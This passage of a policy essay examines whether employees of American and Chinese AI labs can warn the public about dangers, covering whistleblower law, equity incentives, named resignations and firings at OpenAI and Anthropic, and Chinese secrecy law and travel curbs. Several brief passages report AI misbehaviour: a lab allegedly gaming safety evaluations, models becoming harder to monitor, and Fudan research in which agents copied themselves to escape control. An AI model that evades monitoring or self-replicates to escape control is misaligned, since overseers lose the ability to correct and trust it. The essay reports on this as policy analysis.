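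In a complaint to the SEC that same month, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements punished employees for criticizing it, made them give up whistleblower rewards, and required them to get its consent before sharing confidential information with federal authorities. Nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted. The 2024 changes were mostly voluntary and, as Bullock and Arnold observed, did not change the law that had allowed such contracts. SB 53 has since banned contracts that block the reports it protects, but those reports go to officials and managers, not the public.

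The changes also didn't affect confidentiality agreements. Kokotajlo avoided the non-disparagement agreement, but said he was still "not completely free to speak" because of what he had signed when he joined. Trade secret law also limits what employees can say. Wilson and colleagues explain that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who share secrets with government officials or a lawyer, but not with the media. The immunity applies only to reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law, so here too, warnings about dangerous but legal conduct aren't covered.

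Equity still gives employees a reason to stay quiet, even without a clause that lets the company take it back. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An employee who loses her job also loses her unvested shares, and courts have not settled whether a whistleblower can recover their value.

Company policies on whistleblowing vary. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns bans retaliation and recognises the right to report to government agencies, but AIWI questions whether the ban is legally binding. In January 2026, OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, scored companies on whether they clearly state that their contracts can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic got 10 out of 10, and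 OpenAI and Google got 7. Meta and xAI got 0, as did the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

### A failed test and three people to tell

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco learns that her lab's unreleased model has failed a safety test. The lab has broken no law, and her managers refuse to act. She wants to tell someone outside the lab.

She should first check, preferably with a lawyer, whether the lab has really broken no law. If its published framework promised extra safeguards after such a result, ignoring the result could violate SB 53, and she could report that violation whatever her job. A lab with a vague framework gives its staff less protection, because they have less to report.

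If the framework is vague and she works on safety testing, SB 53 probably lets her tell the state attorney general or a federal regulator which test the model failed, what it did, and how her managers responded. But the result has to suggest a catastrophic risk. A model that attacked a simulated power grid on its own initiative might qualify, while one that gave a human attacker excellent instructions probably wouldn't. She would be wise to leave out training methods and code that the official doesn't need, because her trade secret immunity is doubtful when no law has been broken. A colleague in sales who saw the same result might have no protection.

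The report may achieve little. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

Giving the result to a journalist would probably breach her confidentiality agreement, and none of the American laws above would protect her, even if the danger were imminent. Unless she has signed a non-disparagement agreement, she could still voice her fears without revealing the result, though the lab might dismiss her for that. Another employee in the survey thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent, significant concerns.

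An **outside evaluator** is usually neither a government authority nor the employee's manager, so an employee who talks to one has no special protection either. If the lab has hired the evaluator and authorised staff to share test results, she can answer questions within those limits. Without that permission, even a cautious conversation is risky. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026 after finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, while they said they had shared nothing confidential.

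Her safest option may be AIWI's Third Opinion service, which lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. She could ask how worrying a certain kind of test result would be, without naming the lab or the model. The answer could help her decide whether to go to the attorney general, but her question wouldn't give the expert anything to publish.

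### How often employees expose fraud

Researchers know much more about whistleblowing on corporate fraud than on AI. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than auditors or the SEC did. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

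Some estimates of employees' role are much higher. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) cites a 2007 report by the National Whistleblower Center that credited whistleblowers with detecting 43% of fraud in private corporations, compared with 19% for professional auditors. The Center campaigns for whistleblowers, so the 17% is probably the safer figure for large companies.

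Both figures leave out undiscovered frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. The estimate is based on former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies had to find new auditors and faced unusually close scrutiny, which exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If employees expose 17% of the frauds that come to light, they expose about 6% of all frauds, although the two studies cover somewhat different cases.

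Money made a large difference in the 2010 study. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers. An AI researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law can expect no such reward, and her unvested equity gives her a reason to keep quiet.

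## What American lab employees have said, and what happened to them

American law gives lab employees little protection when they warn the public, but some have done it anyway. Their cases are the most direct test of premise 3, that American employees can speak about the dangers they see and that some will.

| When | Who | What they told the public | New fact or belief | Cost to the speaker | What followed |
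|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | Superintelligence is coming and is dangerous; OpenAI's security was weak | Mostly belief, with some facts about the company | Lost his job in April, before he spoke | OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal |
| June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Contracts stop staff from warning about risks | Belief, plus one disputed fact from an organiser | Six withheld their names | OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July |
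| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | The world is in peril | Belief | Gave up his job | Wide attention, little of it in Washington |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT is a mistake | Belief about a public plan | Gave up her job | As for Sharma |
| July 2026 | 1,134 lab employees, later over 1,300 | Governments should help build the tools for pacing | Belief | None reported | Several chief executives backed pacing in September |
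| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic are racing irresponsibly | Belief, plus what colleagues say privately | Gave up his job | A Senate bill gained support; New York City's council invited him to testify |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Coxon is right, and there is no plan yet for superintelligence | Belief, plus an admission about the company | None reported | Millions read his post |
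| October 2026 | David Robinson, OpenAI | The company's culture is broken | Belief, based on public incidents | Gave up his job | OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safeguards |
| October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, formerly of OpenAI | Staff are now afraid to speak; models are getting harder to monitor | Facts about their dismissals, belief about the rest | Lost their jobs before they spoke | Twenty members of Congress questioned OpenAI |

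### The cases before July 2026

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo wrote in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner was an ally of OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had joined a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, so company politics may have played a part.

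Aschenbrenner gave his own account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the supposed leak was a document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said that OpenAI had earlier given him a warning for sending board members a memo about its weak defences against foreign spies. OpenAI has said that it did not dismiss him over these concerns. Only an insider could have told the public about such a memo, and the public heard of it only after he had lost his job.

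Right to Warn, an open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, appeared in the same month. Its 13 signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and they gave very little detail about them. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Because of the agreements, readers couldn't tell whether the signatories had anything more alarming to report.

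Other employees briefly criticized their lab as they left. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 after complaining in an internal farewell message of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company, according to TechBriefly (2026). He addressed the warning to colleagues, and it happened to become public.

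Sharma and Hitzig resigned in the same week of February 2026. Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote about the state of the world in general and said he wanted to write poetry. Hitzig objected to the advertisements OpenAI was introducing in ChatGPT, which the company had already announced. Neither revealed a hidden danger in a model. That same week, Hieu Pham of OpenAI posted, without resigning, that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing", according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*. The same article noted that most people at the labs remained optimistic, and that the subject received little attention in Congress or the White House.

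### Warnings that executives shared

The largest public warning was Pacing the Frontier, a petition that lab employees published on 28 July 2026. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Nolan found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the unsettled political climate in Washington.

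A copy of the list from that day survives in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). It has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

By September the total had passed 1,300, and by October OpenAI's share had grown to 394.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did several of its other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with the company's leader. Google employs many times more people than Anthropic but supplied far fewer signatures, which fits the idea that staff speak more readily when their leaders do. It also fits the simpler explanation that people who worry about AI prefer to work at Anthropic. Most of Google's staff also don't build frontier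 models.

Coxon's resignation on 8 September is a better test, because he criticised the companies themselves. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He also reported that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press but express them in private. Coxon's first post had 172 million views by mid-September (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

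Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Both men said this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and no report suggests that the company punished either of them. This is evidence for premise 3, because it shows that an employee of a large American lab can tell millions of people that the lab's product may kill them.

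But their bosses were saying similar things. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* covers his post along with those of Coxon and Hubinger, and an essay in which OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warned of AI agents that could escape human control. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed the same day.

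Hubinger also defended his employer, writing that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Coxon, who wrote that it was behaving irresponsibly, had already resigned. In most cases on record, current employees say under their own names that AI is dangerous or that nobody knows how to control it, but people who say their own company is behaving badly tend to be leaving. Robinson is another example. He led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and announced in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that he was leaving after three and a half years.

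The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports Robinson's complaint that OpenAI hurries from launch to launch with too little room for care. He argued that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He had watched the company prepare its launch reports for years, which makes his judgement credible, but the example he gave, the attack on Hugging Face, was already widely known.

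These cases do not establish that executives' agreement is what makes it safe for employees to speak. In September 2026 nearly all the leaders of the main labs said they were worried, so hardly any worried employees disagreed with them about the danger. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a lab's leaders insisted that their models were safe and a named employee said otherwise and kept the job, and none of these cases fits that description.

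### Three dismissals, two accounts

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

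OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not say what the violations were.

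The researchers gave their side on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said that the company accused her of getting into an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had received access to the account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. They write that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

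Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read that text for signs of trouble. Developers could lose this check if they adopt designs that put less of the reasoning into readable text. According to the letter, Balesni discussed the work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

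OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before firing them, according to Constantin. It found disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Someone leaking secrets might use disappearing messages, but so might a cautious person discussing something delicate but permitted, and many people leave the setting on by default.

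The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI may have found real breaches of its rules, and the three may still have believed they were doing their jobs, because they say OpenAI was writing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Nothing published so far shows whether OpenAI would have fired people for the same breaches if they had been sharing information with, say, a supplier.

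The case resembles Aschenbrenner's. Both times, OpenAI fired safety staff over information that had gone to outsiders, and the staff said they had first removed whatever was sensitive. The content of their views seems to have mattered less. Korbak and his colleagues quote Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, as calling monitorability fragile and in decline, so they agreed with him on that subject. Wang had signed the July statement by name, but so had hundreds of others at OpenAI, including Pachocki, so her signature is an unlikely reason for her firing. This evidence suggests that talking privately with an outside expert puts an employee at more risk than publicly stating fears.

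Such conversations can matter more to the public than the statements do. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, and Korbak had been its main source of technical answers. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed them, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

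They also write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff from before and after the dismissals. But the firings could plausibly have this effect even if OpenAI was right to fire them. Its employees know that three safety researchers suddenly lost their jobs but don't know exactly which rule to avoid breaking, so a careful employee would talk to outsiders less.

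Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups.

### How many new facts came out

None of the named people in the table appears to have published a dangerous test result that a company was withholding. Most stated beliefs. The closest things to new facts were about the companies: Aschenbrenner's memo on security, the disputed Bing release, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, and the circumstances of the October dismissals.

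Coxon's and Marks's reports of what senior colleagues think are also, in a sense, facts that outsiders could not have observed, but they were less new than the reaction implied. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% when the question was about losing control of it. Most of those researchers didn't work at frontier labs. Coxon and Hubinger confirmed that people building the most capable models feel the same way.

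Facts about particular models came from people who hid their identities. On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported concerns about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model, which some feared would make the model harder to monitor. OpenAI released Astra two days later. This may be the best single example in favour of premise 3, because an anonymous source got a specific technical concern to the public before the launch. The leak apparently also led to rumours inside OpenAI that the three researchers were involved, which they deny. They say the article damaged their own work.

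Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two other employees gave a warning that might have mattered more. They told OpenAI's executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Constantin takes this from the House Democrats' letter, which relies on reporting by *The New York Times*. The lawmakers add that OpenAI left these warnings out when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

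At least two insiders knew about the weakness, but there is no known public warning from before the attack. The public found out after the attack, when reporters asked who had seen it coming. This is only one case, and better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. But OpenAI claims that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the events, which suggests that better monitoring could at least have given some notice.

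### What the missing names suggest

About 24% of the July signatories withheld their names. Two years earlier, six of the 13 signatories of the Right to Warn letter (46%) did so, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. In July 2026, hundreds of current OpenAI employees signed openly. That is a large change, but the two texts are hardly comparable, because the 2024 signatories accused their employers of silencing them and the 2026 signatories blamed no company.

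The 267 anonymous signatures on the July statement are more worrying because the statement was mild. It made a cautious request to the government, and in many cases the anonymous signatories' own chief executive or chief scientist had signed it too. If nearly a quarter of signatories still wouldn't sign by name, the proportion who would publicly reveal a failed safety test must be far smaller than the proportion who did sign by name.

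Fear of their employer is only one possible reason some signatories stayed anonymous. They may also have worried about online harassment, their visas, or a later employer who disliked the idea of pacing, or they may have wanted to avoid publicity. The list names each anonymous signatory's employer, so comparing the anonymous share at each company would help. If staff mainly feared their own bosses, that share should be lowest at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed. A similar share at every company would suggest other causes.

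The list also can't show how many people agreed but didn't sign, perhaps because even an anonymous signature felt risky or pointless.

### The employees who said nothing

A more general objection is that all these cases are of people who spoke, so we can't learn much from counting them about how often American lab employees stay silent. The table would look the same whether a hundred people had seen serious dangers and kept quiet or everyone with something serious to report had already reported it.

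The best evidence about employees who haven't spoken publicly comes from confidential interviews, and much of it is old. For a report commissioned by the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes what some of them said in private. One thought their lab had a lax approach to safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another said their lab expected to build a highly capable system soon but couldn't contain it if it tried to escape. Technical staff at many labs considered their lab's security too weak to stop a determined and sophisticated thief.

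One person with direct knowledge of a lab's practices judged that the lab was gaming its safety evaluations. This nearly matches Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case and is more specific than almost anything named employees have told the public. Gladstone withheld the names of the people and the labs, so no outsider could check the claim or do much about it.

Many of these employees had considered going public. According to Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, they expected that they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they did. This obstacle is different from the contracts and equity that dominate the legal debate. A whistleblower law would do little about it, because a court can make a company rehire someone but can't make its executives listen to her.

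Gladstone did not interview a random sample of staff, it selected the excerpts, and it wanted the government to intervene. Its interviews can therefore show that some people had serious concerns and kept them from the public, but not what fraction of staff did. They also predate the events of 2026, after which far more employees shared those concerns. Repeating the interviews, with the same questions at each lab, would be more informative than another dozen resignation letters.

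The argument for staying quiet also depends on whether influence inside a lab is worth much. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring did so internally, and the executives put the schedule first. But a worried employee who stays might win the next argument or notice the next danger.

On 8 October, the day the three dismissed researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. People who leave can speak more freely about their beliefs, as Coxon did, and their departure may itself attract attention. But they can no longer see what happens inside the labs, and the staff most willing to warn the public are probably the most likely to follow his advice.

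The earlier arithmetic illustrates the trade-off, again with invented numbers. If 20 of the same lab's 200 insiders are especially safety-minded and have a 5.5% chance each of speaking, while the other 180 have 0.5% each, the average is still 1% and the chance of at least one warning is still 87%. If the 20 resign, they can still warn about what they have already seen, but only the other 180 are left to notice the next danger, and the chance that at least one of them speaks is 59%.

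## What Chinese lab employees can say

Many American lab employees have said publicly that AI frightens them, but hardly any have revealed a test result that their company was withholding. Premise 4, that Chinese employees in the same position could not speak, is best judged against that record. Taken literally, the premise is false, because people at Chinese labs have voiced fears about AI under their own names. It is more plausible that they could not reveal new facts about their lab's own models, since both the company and the state can punish them for it.

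### State secrets and company secrets

The heaviest penalties, which can include life in prison, are for giving state secrets to foreigners. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines these secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. The 2024 revision kept an already broad definition, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024).

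A failed safety test at a private lab isn't automatically a state secret, because China's state secrets law requires a formal procedure to make it one. *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, a memo from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the revision mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. A lab that works for the army probably has such access, but one that only sells a chatbot may not. The authorities have not said whether they have classified any lab's safety tests.

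An employee may find it hard to tell what she is allowed to reveal. The revision added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do harm if they got out. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the law doesn't clearly define them. The law also covers people who resign from posts involving secrets (The Atlas News' *China Passes Revised Keeping State Secrets Law* (2024)), so leaving the job wouldn't free her to talk. A regulation in force since September 2024 requires bodies that can classify information to list their secret matters (China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024)), but this helps only people who can see the lists.

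The courts have applied the law to commercial information before. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for arranging the sale of a database on China's oil industry to an American company. His supporters said the authorities had declared the data secret only after the deal.

China's trade secret law applies to every lab, whether or not it works for the state. A serious leak can bring up to ten years in prison, and since 2021 passing trade secrets to a foreign organisation has been a separate offence. The United States also jails people for stealing trade secrets, so the two countries differ less here than it may seem.

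Chinese labour law formally protects employees from dismissal better than American law does. A company needs a legal ground to fire an employee, and if it has none, she can ask for her job back or for double the normal severance pay. But a serious breach of company rules is a legal ground, and leaking a confidential test result would probably count. A Chinese employer can also ban employees from working for competitors for up to two years after they leave if it pays them compensation, so an engineer who resigned in protest might have to leave the field for that long. California law doesn't allow such bans.

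All these laws exist, but there seems to be no public case of a prosecutor or employer using them against someone who warned about a dangerous model, so it is an inference that they would.

### Rumours and deleted posts

Chinese police can detain a person for up to ten days, without a trial, for spreading rumours that disturb public order. Since 2015, inventing or knowingly spreading false reports of a disaster, epidemic or emergency has also been a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Early warnings usually contain some errors, so laws against false reports can deter people whose warnings are mostly right.

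Online platforms are responsible for removing banned content, so they have reason to delete doubtful posts before an official complains. But the censors' main concern is politics. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that regulators focus on keeping AI-generated content within state rules and away from sensitive subjects.

Censorship also makes public statements harder to interpret. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, experts who understand the system generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and prominent people may promote a message because they were told to, whether or not they agree with it. Public alarm or calm about AI from a Chinese scientist is therefore weaker evidence of their private views than it would be from an American.

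### Passports

In early 2025, DeepSeek's executives barred some research staff from traveling abroad freely, three people familiar with the company told Osawa and Liu (*DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*). DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that nobody had confirmed how many of them the rule covered, or whether it came from the company or the state.

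At about the same time, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that travellers would divulge confidential information, or that Washington would detain them as bargaining chips (The Korea Times, 2025). Officials in technology centres including Beijing and Shanghai issued the warnings, but there was no formal ban, according to GZERO Media (2025).

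By May 2026 the restrictions had spread. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* covers a Bloomberg report that several companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, on the grounds that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. The authorities reportedly chose people by how much their work matters to the country, not only by seniority (Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*). Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to questions.

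These reports agree, but they rely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published a written rule. None of them suggests that the curbs are meant to stop safety warnings. They could still have that effect, because a researcher without a passport can't confide in a foreign colleague at a conference abroad or leave the country before going public.

The reports also count against the strongest form of premise 4. People familiar with DeepSeek described its internal rules to foreign journalists even though the Chinese government was guarding the company closely. If some of those people were employees, then staff there can leak information.

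### Telling the state

An employee can report a danger to the authorities in several ways. In September 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to set up systems for whistleblowers and internal informants, with large rewards and strict protection. The instruction covers "major hidden dangers" as well as serious violations of the law, so it covers more than most of the American laws do. But it is guidance to officials and gives employees no rights they could enforce in court.

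China's workplace safety rules offer up to 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) for reporting serious hazards. The internet regulator runs a hotline for illegal online content, and there is a newer one for cybersecurity incidents. None of these channels was designed for a tester to report that an unreleased model has failed an evaluation, and it isn't publicly known whether any lab employee has used them to do so.

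Senior people have better access to the country's leaders. The Party's Politburo regularly invites scientists to lecture its members, and it held a session on AI in April 2025. The Decoder reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, now receives invitations to meet the country's leaders. Journalists at the state news agency Xinhua also write confidential reports for officials on subjects the press doesn't cover openly. A worried founder could probably get a warning to the leadership within days, but a junior tester would first have to convince the founder, whose company might lose money if the tester is right.

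A warning to the state may be enough to stop the danger. Beijing can order a lab to halt a project, whereas California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless the lab has broken a law. But if the public never hears of the warning, nobody outside the government can check whether officials acted on it, and other labs, including American ones about to train a similar model, don't learn what to look for. The state might also want to use a dangerous ability itself, and it would learn from a confidential report that the ability exists.

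In software security, the Chinese state has insisted on hearing about flaws first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the internet relied on, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. Rules in force since September 2021 also forbid researchers to publish a flaw before a fix is ready, or to give the details to foreigners other than the product's maker.

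### Li Wenliang's warning

The best-known Chinese warning of recent years came from Li Wenliang, an eye specialist at Wuhan Central Hospital. On 30 December 2019 he told a private chat group of former medical school classmates that seven people linked to a local seafood market had SARS, the disease that killed hundreds of people in China in 2003. He attached a patient's laboratory report. Later that evening he corrected himself, saying that the virus was a coronavirus but its exact type was still unclear. He asked his classmates to warn their families but not to pass the message on. Within hours, screenshots were circulating online.

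City health officials already knew about the outbreak and had sent hospitals an internal notice the same day. On 31 December they announced 27 cases of pneumonia and said there was no clear evidence that it spread between people. On 1 January Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and national television repeated the announcement. Two days later police made Li sign a letter stating that he had made untrue comments and seriously disturbed social order. He returned to work, caught the virus, and published the letter at the end of January. He died on 7 February.

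His death caused an outburst of anger online, including demands for free speech that censors deleted. China's top anti-corruption body, the National Supervisory Commission, sent investigators to Wuhan and reported on 19 March. The commission noted that Li had not verified his information and that part of it was inaccurate, but concluded that the police letter was improper and that officers had not followed procedure. The police withdrew the letter, apologised to his family and disciplined two officers. The inquiry did not change the rules that allow police to treat a mistaken early warning as a rumour.

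Li's case shows that a new fact can get out quickly in China, but also that the response can limit what comes out afterward. Ai Fen, who ran the hospital's emergency department, had shared the laboratory report that reached Li, and the hospital reprimanded her for it. She told a Chinese magazine that March that if she had known what was coming, she would have ignored the reprimand and told everyone she could. Censors removed the interview, but readers kept it circulating by reposting it in emoji and Morse code.

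Meanwhile the authorities took until 20 January to confirm publicly that the virus spread between people, and sealed off Wuhan on 23 January. Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, estimated that the same restrictions three weeks earlier would have prevented 95% of China's cases up to the end of February. That would have been 2 January, the day before Li signed the letter. A public warning alone would have achieved less than restrictions. But the state's knowledge of the outbreak throughout those weeks didn't protect people who had heard that there was no clear evidence of contagion.

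A lab employee's warning could be easier to suppress than Li's, but officials might have less reason to suppress it. Doctors in several hospitals were seeing patients with the same illness, so the outbreak would have become obvious without Li. A lab can keep a test result among ten people and may be able to work out who leaked it. But Li embarrassed city officials, who controlled the police, whereas a failed test at a private company might embarrass only the company, and officials might welcome the news. They are less likely to welcome it if the company is DeepSeek, which has something like the status of a national treasure.

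### What Chinese insiders have said

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published a personal statement on his blog on 13 September 2026. He writes kernels, the low-level routines that make models run fast on chips, and he expects AI to write them as well as he does within a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates much of the post. Liu imagines that either everyone will live well or a few technology companies will keep the best AI for themselves. He writes that even if he slowed down or sabotaged training, other companies would still end his career, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

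Liu called the good future communism and then stopped, worried that the censors would block anything more. He was at least partly joking, but he cut short a remark about China's political system while writing freely about AI. Five days later, the post was still online, and prominent Chinese outlets, one of them state-owned, had covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek had neither supported him nor asked him to take it down.

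The post is good evidence that a Chinese lab employee can publicly express dread about what he is building. It is much weaker evidence about whether he could criticise his employer. Liu praises DeepSeek for giving its models away and reveals nothing about their faults. He is angry at Anthropic, and compares its control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Chinese officials also criticise Anthropic, so it was a safe target. An American equivalent would be an Anthropic researcher who warned about AI in general and blamed Beijing.

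Executives have spoken too. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), said AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for all the world". Tang is also trying to build such systems. jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and in June Tang predicted on X that China would match Claude Mythos before the end of the year (ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*). Like Amodei, he warns about a technology while racing to develop it, and as a co-founder he runs little risk of being fired for the warning.

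Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks as well. If he is right, premise 1 explains part of the Chinese silence. Thorbecke also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-authored by Liang, that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". Because this is a disclosure by the company, it doesn't show what staff could say without permission.

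Researchers outside the companies say more. Will Knight, a journalist who visited China in the summer of 2026, told WIRED that safety was a major theme at a conference in Beijing and came up often at the labs and companies he visited. The magazine headlined his article on the trip "I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too". The people he met worried about hackers misusing AI and agents running amok, though he thought they feared a financial crash or a runaway hacking spree more than an AI takeover. A professor at Fudan University in Shanghai showed him work in which agents, with a little nudging, copied themselves to other systems and looked for ways to escape control.

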